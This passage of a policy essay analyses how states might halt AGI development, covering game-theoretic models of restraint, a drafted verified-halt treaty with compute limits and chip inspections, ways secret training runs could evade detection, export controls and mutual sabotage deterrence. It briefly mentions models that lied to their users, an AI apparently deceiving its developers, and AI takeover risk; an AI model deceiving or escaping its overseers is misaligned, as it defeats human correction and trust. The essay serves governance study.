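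The bigger problem is that the calculation treats ten companies' decisions as independent, when one law binds every company in a country. If Congress banned further training and enforced the ban, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all have to stop at once. Companies also react to one another, so a company that would gladly stop alongside its rivals might continue if they continued.

A more realistic version of the illustration has five companies in each of two countries. Each government imposes a halt with probability 0.59, and each company then obeys with probability 0.99 because its executives fear prison. The halt succeeds with probability 0.59² × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.31. If each country instead had one state project and the governments were equally willing to halt, both projects would stop with probability 0.59², or about 0.35. The two probabilities are close because both cases require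 the same two governments to agree, which is much less certain than the companies' obedience.

State projects have a larger advantage if governments cannot control their companies. If each company had only a 0.9 probability of obeying the law, the probability of a successful halt would fall to about 0.12. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought essay on merging Western AGI projects similarly suggested to them that one project might be much easier to stop than many because fewer people would have to agree. One of the two researchers accepted this but added that the US government could also pause many projects easily if it regulated them all heavily.

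### Regulators and competitors

The illustration also assumes that a government is as willing to stop its own project as other people's. If running a project lowered each government's probability of agreeing to a halt from 0.59 to below 0.56, the well-regulated companies would be easier to stop than the state projects.

A government that only regulates AI gives up tax revenue and some useful products when it orders a halt. A government that is building AGI also gives up its own programme, which its generals may be counting on, and has to overrule the officials who run it. Because it is a competitor as well as a regulator, its willingness to order a halt could well fall by more than the illustration allows.

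However, a government can think like a competitor without owning a laboratory, as Jay Clayton's insistence on being first suggests. Scott Kupor, his vice chair on the Super Intelligence Force, sounded like a regulator in October when he said officials would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own safety. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that in the same interview he said the goal was to "continue to win" and that slowing down would not stop America's adversaries. If most officials already agree with him, taking over the laboratories might not make the government much less willing to stop AGI development.

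This attitude is not new. Tomasik's essay quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked staff and cadets at the West Point military academy whether the government might prevent advanced AI because of its dangers. They thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

Governments have signed many arms-control agreements, but some scholars doubt that these agreements held back much technology. Ted Greenwood, whom the Center on Long-Term Risk essay quotes, wrote in 1986 that no agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and could make. He allowed that one treaty might have limited the number of warheads the Soviet Union put on each existing missile. The legal scholar John McGinnis expected an agreement on AI weapons to face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament.

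Greenwood's finding partly reflects which agreements governments choose to sign, since they seldom agree to give up something they badly want. The 100-interceptor limit on America's Safeguard system fits this pattern, because the system would not have worked well anyway. The limit is therefore a discouraging precedent for AGI, which both governments may want very much.

### When two governments would keep a bargain

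Supporters of state projects can reply that governments don't need to trust each other if each can punish the other for cheating. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat.

Suppose two governments decide each year whether to restrain their AGI projects or race. If both restrain their projects, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. A government that races while the other restrains its project gets 5 that year, but its rival finds out, and both race every year after that, getting 1 each time.

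Each government cares less about later years. The letter d is the weight that it gives next year compared with this year, somewhere between 0 and 1. A payoff of 3 next year is worth 3d today, a payoff of 3 the year after is worth 3d², and so on. If both governments always restrain, each gets a total of:

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

A government that cheats now gets 5 once and 1 every year after that:

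5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Restraint holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5. The cheat gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year, so cheating brings no net gain if next year counts at least half as much as this one. Most governments would probably meet that condition, although d also has to account for the chance that the agreement will collapse for other reasons, such as a new president withdrawing from it.

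So far the illustration assumes that the victim can always retaliate. AGI might give the cheat a decisive advantage, after which nobody could punish it. Let w be the probability that cheating wins for good, in which case the cheat keeps getting 5 every year. Otherwise it gets 1 a year, as before. Its average payoff in each later year is therefore 5w + (1 − w), or 1 + 4w, and cheating is worth:

5 + d(1 + 4w)/(1 − d)

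The same steps as before now give 3 ≥ 5 − 4d(1 − w), which simplifies to d(1 − w) ≥ 0.5. The more likely a cheat is to win outright, the more the governments must care about the future:

| Probability that cheating wins for good (w) | Smallest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 or more | None |

Restraint cannot hold if w is 0.5 or higher. At 0.5, the governments would have to care about next year as much as this year, and above 0.5 they would have to care about it more, but d is always below 1, which means they care about next year less.

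The argument that two governments can police each other works best for ordinary weapons, where one that cheats gains an edge but its rival can still respond. The argument gets weaker as AI approaches the point where a short lead might be decisive, so an agreement between the two governments would be easier to keep if they made it early. Inspections that caught cheating quickly would also help, because the cheating government would have less time to get ahead.

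An agreement among ten companies, unlike one between two governments, requires all ten to care enough about the future not to cheat, so the most impatient company can break it. A start-up that will run out of money in six months has little reason to care about the years after that. But a government can make cheating less attractive to a company by threatening its executives with prison, while nobody can do the same to the leaders of a superpower.

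These results depend on the payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would be so dangerous to its own builder that governments already have a reason to restrain themselves and mainly lack trust in each other.

### One Western project or several

The number of projects could fall without any treaty if the US government merged the American ones or closed all but the leader. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would be bad overall, but are very unsure. They don't think a single American project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could share the revenue and both cover their costs.

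A single project would have no Western rivals to race against. Davidson and Hadshar doubt this would help much, because regulation could also slow the companies down, and competition sometimes encourages them to publish safety research and expose each other's mistakes. One critic said he had seen no such competition over safety. He later pointed out that he and other customers had switched to more capable models even though those models lied to them. One of the researchers conceded the point, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

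The project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling America's chips might give the project a longer lead and more time to be careful. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang raise a similar worry in passages quoted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* (2025), saying that such a project assumes rivals would accept permanent inferiority instead of trying to stop it.

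Government management might also slow the work. One commenter blamed it for the slow progress of nuclear fusion, arguing that officials spent half a century funding one type of reactor and neglected the alternatives. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and materials. Davidson and Hadshar treat bureaucratic delay mainly as a reason the American lead might shrink, but someone who wants to prevent AGI would welcome the delay.

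Security matters to prevention because a thief who steals a model creates another project to stop. A commenter used admittedly invented numbers to show how having more projects could raise the risk of theft. If hackers have a 50% chance of robbing a single project, and a 33% chance of robbing each of three projects when they split their efforts, their chance of robbing at least one rises to 70%. Like the example of the ten companies, this assumes independence. If the three projects used similar defences, the hackers would tend to succeed or fail against all of them together, and the total risk would be lower. One of the researchers thought the government could protect between two and five projects well enough. A merged project might be easier to infiltrate if it employed 1,000 people where three companies had employed 300.

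The same critic compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. If each project carried an independent 5% risk of disaster, five projects would carry a combined risk of about 23%. The researcher replied that more projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe, and that one success could help everyone else. This reply won't satisfy people who think a single failure would be fatal.

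Davidson and Hadshar worry most about concentration of power. A single project would be close to the government and have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct, so a small group might use it to seize control of the country. They suggest, as one safeguard, that the project train and test the basic models while more than five companies adapt and sell them. But the government could drop such safeguards later, and they have not seen a plan that would reliably prevent this. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests shared control by several countries as a protection.

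Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of AI taking over at under 10%, and some readers thought their conclusion depended on this estimate. Someone who fears a takeover by AI more than a coup by people might prefer a single project. In the wider debate about state control, Ackerman wants the state to own the AI companies, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats calls for central control as something that accompanies every major technology.

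One commenter thought a single project could more easily pause to investigate a warning sign, such as an AI that seemed to be deceiving its developers, because it would not fall behind a Western rival. This seems right for pauses of a few weeks or months. A longer halt would be harder if the government had created the project to beat China, and outsiders could not impose one if the people running the project had taken control of the government.

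A government could gain much of this ability to stop without merging any laboratories. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that developers could need a central body's approval for any training run that would produce a significantly more capable model. The critic who made the urn argument thought rules that strict already amounted to centralisation. They do centralise the decision to stop, which a prevention strategy needs, but they leave the laboratories under separate ownership. The body would still answer to a government that might want to win the race, but it would not have to shut down a project of its own.

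## A verified halt agreed between a few states

Two governments that agreed to stop building AGI would each need a way to check that the other had stopped. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a fifteen-article draft of such an agreement. Each member would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone else from building it on its territory. The draft has no general exemption for military or national security projects, whereas Europe's and California's frontier AI laws leave out much government work.

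The proposed agreement does not rely on promises alone. The paper lists a secret project run by one of the members among the threats to the agreement.

### What the draft requires

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which other powers might join later. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and checks training runs. The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Neither government would likely sign without this protection, but it would also let each of them shield its own project.

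The limits on training use a count of FLOP (floating-point operations), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer carries out:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

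The ban would start below the scale of some existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous and better methods will make models trained at the limit more capable over time.

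A defence ministry would have to obey the same limits as a company. To train a model with 10²³ FLOP, it would have to show inspectors from both countries its code and give them supervised access to its data. The draft treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government could not excuse one by saying the model was only for logistics or translation.

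To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. That deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest ones, since the proposal's timetable allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. Inspectors would check whether anyone was training a new model, using tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If the technical body could not be sure that no one was, the operator would have to switch the hardware off.

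The technical body would also track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and factories it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A government that wanted to start a secret project after signing would therefore have trouble getting chips.

Limits on chips would gradually become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer chips. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Some of this work could continue under monitoring, and the rest would be illegal. Members could not fund, host or publish the banned research, so a military research agency could not pay a foreign university to do it.

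### Classified sites and inspections

Military and intelligence agencies would also have to declare large clusters of AI chips, but the draft allows less intrusive checks on them, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Some such concession is probably unavoidable, because governments will not let a rival's officials move freely around sites such as codebreaking centres. But it weakens the checks where a government would be most likely to hide an AGI project.

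A compromise might resemble the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors waited outside former missile factories and could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes x-ray them, but could not go in. Inspectors outside a data centre could similarly measure its power use, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think these measurements would provide only clues, and that real assurance would also need cameras, monitoring devices on the chips or people inside. As drafted, the rule about switching off unverifiable hardware also covers classified sites, but the country that owned the site could veto the technical body's decision.

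The same problem affects inspections of undeclared sites. A member with credible evidence of a hidden project could request a challenge inspection. Once the council approved it, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, and during that time other members could watch it and search anyone leaving. But approval would require consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own soil. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no such right to refuse a challenge inspection. However, no member has yet requested one.

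This is a serious flaw in a treaty meant to stop state projects, because the countries best able to run such projects could keep inspectors out. A refusal would at least make the other government suspicious. Both governments would continue their own spying. The draft also forbids them to hide prohibited work from each other's satellites or interfere with those satellites.

### Non-members and violators

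Countries that stayed outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members could go beyond sanctions as a last resort and sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A single member could do this without waiting for the council, which would review the action afterwards. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

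The United States and China could each block a council ruling against itself, so each would be deterred mainly by the other's willingness to act alone. Any country could also leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It is hard to imagine either superpower doing so. The paper acknowledges that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, citing North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It mentions a stronger option, in which each superpower installs a switch that can permanently shut down the other's chips, but leaves it out of the draft.

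### Finding a secret training run

Suppose that a government which has signed the agreement secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the limit. Scher and colleagues assume that chips use 8-bit arithmetic and work at half their top speed, in which case one H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run therefore needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.01 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 1.17 million chip-days

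With 10,000 H100s it would take 117 days. Each chip uses 700 watts, or roughly a kilowatt including cooling and other equipment, so the site would need about 10 megawatts. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $310 million, which a state could easily hide in a large defence budget.

A smaller run leaves fewer traces. Each run in this table takes 117 days, and the last column draws on the authors' ratings of detection methods:

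| Size of run | H100s | Power | Cost of chips | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 | 100 MW | $3.1 billion | Satellites, power use, purchase records, informers |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 10 MW | $310 million | The same, and smuggling investigations |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 | 1 MW | $31 million | Purchase records, smuggling investigations, informers; satellites help a little |
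| 10²⁴ FLOP (the limit) | 100 | 0.1 MW | $3 million | Purchase records, smuggling investigations, informers |

The run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellite surveillance is reliable for sites above 10 megawatts but may fail below that. Analysts recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A government could hide one inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter.

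Purchase records could help expose a secret project even if its building were well hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities housing only 15% of the chips. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Even so, the secret run would need only one in every 2,000 of these chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which could supply a project without appearing in its purchase records. They still expect sales records to help, because even classified government programmes probably got their chips through traceable channels at some point.

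The project would also need engineers, electricians and guards, any of whom might reveal it. A defector did more than satellites to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. The draft tries to encourage informers by offering asylum to them and their families and by making their secrecy contracts unenforceable. But an informer might have to come forward quickly, because inspectors who learned of the project two months after training began would have less than two months to stop it.

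### How better algorithms shrink the traces

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls to a third each year. If that continued, the 10,000 chips in the example would fall to 10,000 ÷ 3ᵗ after t years:

| Years of progress | H100s needed for an equally capable model in 117 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 1 | 3,333 | 3.3 MW |
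| 2 | 1,111 | 1.1 MW |
| 4 | 123 | 0.12 MW |
| 6 | 14 | 0.01 MW |

After the first year, satellites could no longer reliably find the site. In a little under six years, the government could train the model on fewer than 16 chips, which the agreement would not require it to declare. A single discovery could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

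The research ban is supposed to prevent this. Scher informally guesses that making the work illegal would reduce it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the work fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the six years would become nearly sixty. That is probably too hopeful, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so a tenth of the effort may produce more than a tenth of the progress. The guess also depends on people fearing prison and investors withdrawing their money, neither of which would affect a secret government laboratory.

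Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into watching the chips in declared sites, controlling new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first of these to become impossible as the number of chips needed for AGI fell. But if governments controlled all new chips, a cheating state would have only the chips it had hidden at the start. AI chips typically last a few years, so a hidden stock would slowly become useless if the research ban held. Without the ban, algorithms would improve faster than the chips wore out.

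### Objections to the draft

The research ban is hard to check. Scher cites a finding that about half the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than eight H100s, and he knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But he argues that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so people trying to push the frontier would eventually need enough chips to attract attention. The number of people with the necessary skills is also small, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands.

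Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban, eight of them aimed at secret projects. One is to pay informers. The US securities regulator gives its informers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests interviews with researchers, sting operations, and search warrants from an international judge. Leaders could announce that secret AI work is a serious offence even when a superior orders it.

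Some of these methods would work well against a company or a rogue professor, but a government could coach the researchers before their interviews and ignore any warrant. Informers are the most promising because they can act against their government's wishes. That advantage may not last, because AI systems are taking over more of the research, leaving fewer people who might talk. Scher recognises that AI systems are harder to detect than human researchers, but adds that monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections.

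A superpower might also break the agreement openly. The draft leaves existing data centres standing so that people can keep using AI. If a government expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 H100s, it could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in under twelve days. Its drafters considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the benefits of existing AI were worth the extra risk, because they expect good monitoring and a willingness to punish cheats to be enough. This is plausible for a small country, but if China or the United States broke the agreement, other governments would have less than twelve days to decide whether to attack it.

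Finally, the two governments might never sign. Scher and colleagues say that neither was worried enough in mid-2025, but that leaders who understood the danger would act. They propose reaching an agreement in stages, beginning with joint declarations and shared information. Their prediction about leaders is the weakest part of the argument, because an official as worried about rivals as Jay Clayton might understand the danger and still refuse to stop.

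Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten raised similar doubts about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for slowing AI down. One called it a wish list because it assumed that the United States would make only good decisions. Another asked what would stop the officials in charge of the limits from abusing them for profit. Scher and colleagues answer this kind of worry about their own agreement by arguing that a race might leave superintelligence in the hands of ten people or fewer.

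### Signing now and stopping later

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, described a conditional AI safety treaty in *Time* in November 2024. Countries could continue developing AI, but they would agree in advance to halt dangerous training if their AI safety institutes judged that humans were close to losing control of AI.

People who disagree about the danger could still sign this treaty, because those who think its trigger will never be met would expect to give up nothing. One reader of Astral Codex Ten who doubts that superintelligence is coming promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year or unemployment above 20%, or if it created a proven security threat such as a new bioweapon.

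Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once somebody has trained such a model, governments have the harder task of controlling its use as well as further training. Waiting also gives countries time to build secret sites.

A conditional treaty would be particularly hard to apply to state projects. The safety institutes could warn only about models they had tested, and a government could keep its best model from them. By contrast, inspectors can enforce a compute limit by finding the chips, without seeing the model. By the time the institutes gave a warning, a government close to AGI might also expect to win outright by cheating, which would make any bargain harder to keep.

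The 2026 papers by Scher and by Koopmanschap and Barten focus instead on preparing the means of verification and leave open when governments should use them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements and found that they mostly covered monitoring declared sites. The proposals covered controlling new chips and finding hidden ones less thoroughly, and none specified how small a site could become before the checks failed. Scher says some of his 28 methods are not yet ready to use.

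Preparation makes sense whether governments want a halt now, later or never. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that secure monitoring devices for chips would take two to five years to develop, so a government that waited for an emergency would have to rely on inspectors and power switches. Agencies could also start recording where chips are before anybody negotiates a treaty. The main drawback is that a government could pay for the research, learn where its rival's data centres were, and keep racing, because better monitoring does not oblige anyone to stop.

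### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China discussed AI risks in 2024 and agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping, during Xi's visit to Washington in late September 2026, agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders would use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

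The Greek news site InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what information the governments would share. Experts interviewed by the broadcaster Voice of America for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or accidentally shutting down a hospital, but they did not expect the talks to extend to comprehensive rules for AI. One of them, Paul Triolo, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

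US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that later talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In a November speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he also expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. Such advice would be useful for commercial models, but a secret state model might never be released.

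Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In the vaguer Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

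Nothing that either government had announced by 21 November would stop a state from building AGI. The agreements set no limit on training and do not require anyone to declare chips, admit inspectors or give up research. The promise about military decisions concerns how armies use AI, so a government could keep it while its own laboratory worked on superintelligence. In Scher and colleagues' plan, declarations and hotlines come in the first two of six stages, and governments do not negotiate limits on training until the third.

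The next steps would require the two countries to discuss chips, which they are still quarrelling about. The Chinese state newspaper's report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, and that two Chinese ministries objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel in Washington that the September results might be near the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says that the two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

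## Stopping another state's project by denying chips or threatening sabotage

A government that cannot get a rival to sign a treaty, or would not trust it to keep one, can still try to stop the rival's AGI project. It can cut off the chips the project needs, as the United States has tried to do to China since 2022, or threaten to sabotage the project if it goes too far. No government has announced such a threat, but strategists have debated the idea since early 2025.

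### Who controls the supply of chips

Making an advanced AI chip requires companies in several countries. Besides TSMC in Taiwan and its Dutch supplier ASML, they include Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most of the chips, and the two South Korean companies and one American company that supply nearly all the fast memory beside the processor. A developer who lost access to any of these suppliers would have trouble finding another as good.

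Most chip manufacturing happens in Asia, but the US government has more power over the supply chain than anyone else. Chip designers nearly everywhere rely on American software, and ASML's best chipmaking machines contain an American-built light source. Under its foreign direct product rule, the Commerce Department claims authority over many foreign goods that depend on American technology, so it can forbid TSMC from making a chip for a Chinese customer. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on American military protection, which gives them another reason to cooperate.

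In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China without a licence, and restricted sales of the equipment for making such chips. Nvidia designed weaker versions that the rule allowed, the A800 and H800. A second rule banned those a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again that summer in return for a share of the revenue, and in December said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. ASML has never shipped its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

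Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the H200 decision as a sign that the US government has not consistently tried to win a race. The decision also suggests that withholding chips is an unreliable way to prevent AGI. Export controls cost American companies sales, so a president always has a reason to trade the controls away.

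The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wants the United States to both protect its lead and promote American AI abroad. It warns that other countries will gradually narrow the gap if the government focuses mainly on protection. But selling more chips to more countries would give inspectors more chips to track if governments ever agreed to a halt.

### How much time denial buys

Chinese developers say export controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. This supports the US-China commission's view that the controls explain most of China's shortage of computing power. But DeepSeek was funded by a rich hedge fund, and other companies may well be short of both money and chips.

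DeepSeek nevertheless trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. For training AI, the H800 could calculate about as fast as the H100, and its main handicap was a slower connection to other chips. V3, which people often cite as proof that chip denial fails, is therefore better evidence that a control with a large loophole fails.

A rough calculation suggests how far a shortage of chips can hold a country back. Suppose again that the computation needed for an equally capable model falls to a third each year, and that a rival has the same methods as the leader but only 1/n of its computing power. It can match the leader's present model after t years, where 3ᵗ = n, or:

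t = ln n ÷ ln 3

A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be about 2.1 years behind, and each further tenfold cut would add only about another 2.1 years. If the rival also doubled its stock of chips every year, it would close the gap by a factor of six each year, so having a tenth of the computing power would delay it by only 1.3 years.

Many estimates put China's actual lag closer to six months. One reason may be that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models. Another may be that American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers instead of to train models.

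Smuggling shortens the delay further. Even 100,000 smuggled H100s, the low end of the halt drafters' estimate, could train a model in about four months with roughly fifty times the computation usually estimated for GPT-4. The chips would have to be in one place or at least well connected. They are probably scattered among many buyers, and a company would struggle to collect them, but the Chinese state could requisition them.

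The state can also pay for chips that few commercial customers would choose. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had made on older machines by a slow and wasteful method. Huawei's AI chips rely on similar methods. Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese regulators have reportedly discouraged large companies from buying some Nvidia chips, which worsens the current shortage but gives Huawei guaranteed customers.

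If China could build its own equivalent of ASML's best machines, the controls would lose most of their effect. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret government-backed effort in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, chip denial could delay a Chinese state project for some years, but it could not sustain a halt meant to last for decades. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably make it possible eventually to build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware.

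### Why denial cannot stop the supplier

The US government can withhold chips from China, but it would be very unlikely to withhold them from its own project. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could in principle cut off new chips to an American project if they acted together. But they would risk the alliance that protects them, and Washington could respond by withholding the parts and software that ASML and TSMC need. The project would also keep the millions of chips already in American data centres, and TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona.

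China has some leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that chipmakers and their suppliers use. In October 2025 it announced strict new export controls on them, then suspended the controls within weeks as part of a trade truce. It was bargaining over trade and technology restrictions, and there was no sign that it wanted American AI companies to stop. A blockade of Taiwan would do much more damage to American AI, but it would also deprive most of the world of chips and might start a war. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

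Chip denial can therefore slow China and could probably stop a Gulf state, but it leaves the country closest to AGI free to continue. It may also give rivals more reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

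### The argument for mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments could turn this temptation to attack into a fairly stable standoff, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a superpower that launched a nuclear attack could expect a devastating one in return.

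The argument starts from rivals' fear of being dominated. A government with the only superintelligence could set a vast number of artificial scientists to work on weapons, and might find a way to defeat other countries' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not safely trust a promise to use this power peacefully. They would also be in danger if the government lost control of the system, so they would have reason to stop the project whether or not they expected the AI to obey its owners.

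The danger would become acute once AI systems did AI research without human involvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. A country that achieved this might turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that rivals can also interfere with a frontier project. Such a project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and some leaders might go on to threaten targets unrelated to AI. A government would start with the milder responses to show that it was serious, and escalate only if the other state persisted.

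If all the major powers know this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none should make one. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff would last some years, until governments could replace it with something easier to verify. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to discuss which kinds of development they would not tolerate and to let each other inspect their data centres. They also want governments not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing a bid for dominance.

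MAIM would not prevent AGI as such, because governments and companies could keep improving their models as long as they stopped short of a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* also urges the United States to stay competitive. To prevent AGI with the same threats, a government would have to make them earlier, when the danger was less obvious. But MAIM would cover state projects as well as private ones, and in its simplest form it would not require a signed agreement.

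### Seeing the danger and agreeing where it begins

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. They think AI fails four of them, because there is no clear red line, rivals cannot reliably see each other's progress, victims may not know who attacked them, and governments do not yet share an understanding of the standoff. They are unsure whether AI meets the other three, which are that a state can still retaliate after a first strike, that its retaliation succeeds, and that the weapons stay under their owners' control.

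Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM relies on disrupting a project before it succeeds instead of retaliating afterwards. They are right about the difference, but a government that plans to disrupt a project still has to know when to act.

A satellite can show that a rival has built a data centre, but not how capable the model inside it is. Under MAIM, spies would have to judge how close a rival was to dominance, which is far harder than checking a limit on computation. Rendall and colleagues note that even published assessments of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) warns that a sudden advance could surprise a rival.

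*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is more confident that spying would work. It predicts that China will track American projects closely, because American security is probably too weak to prevent it. But it adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies might therefore report accurately on an American project without convincing their leaders that it was dangerous. This evidence also mostly concerns companies. A government laboratory with vetted staff and no customers would be harder to spy on, so its rivals would have to act on worse information.

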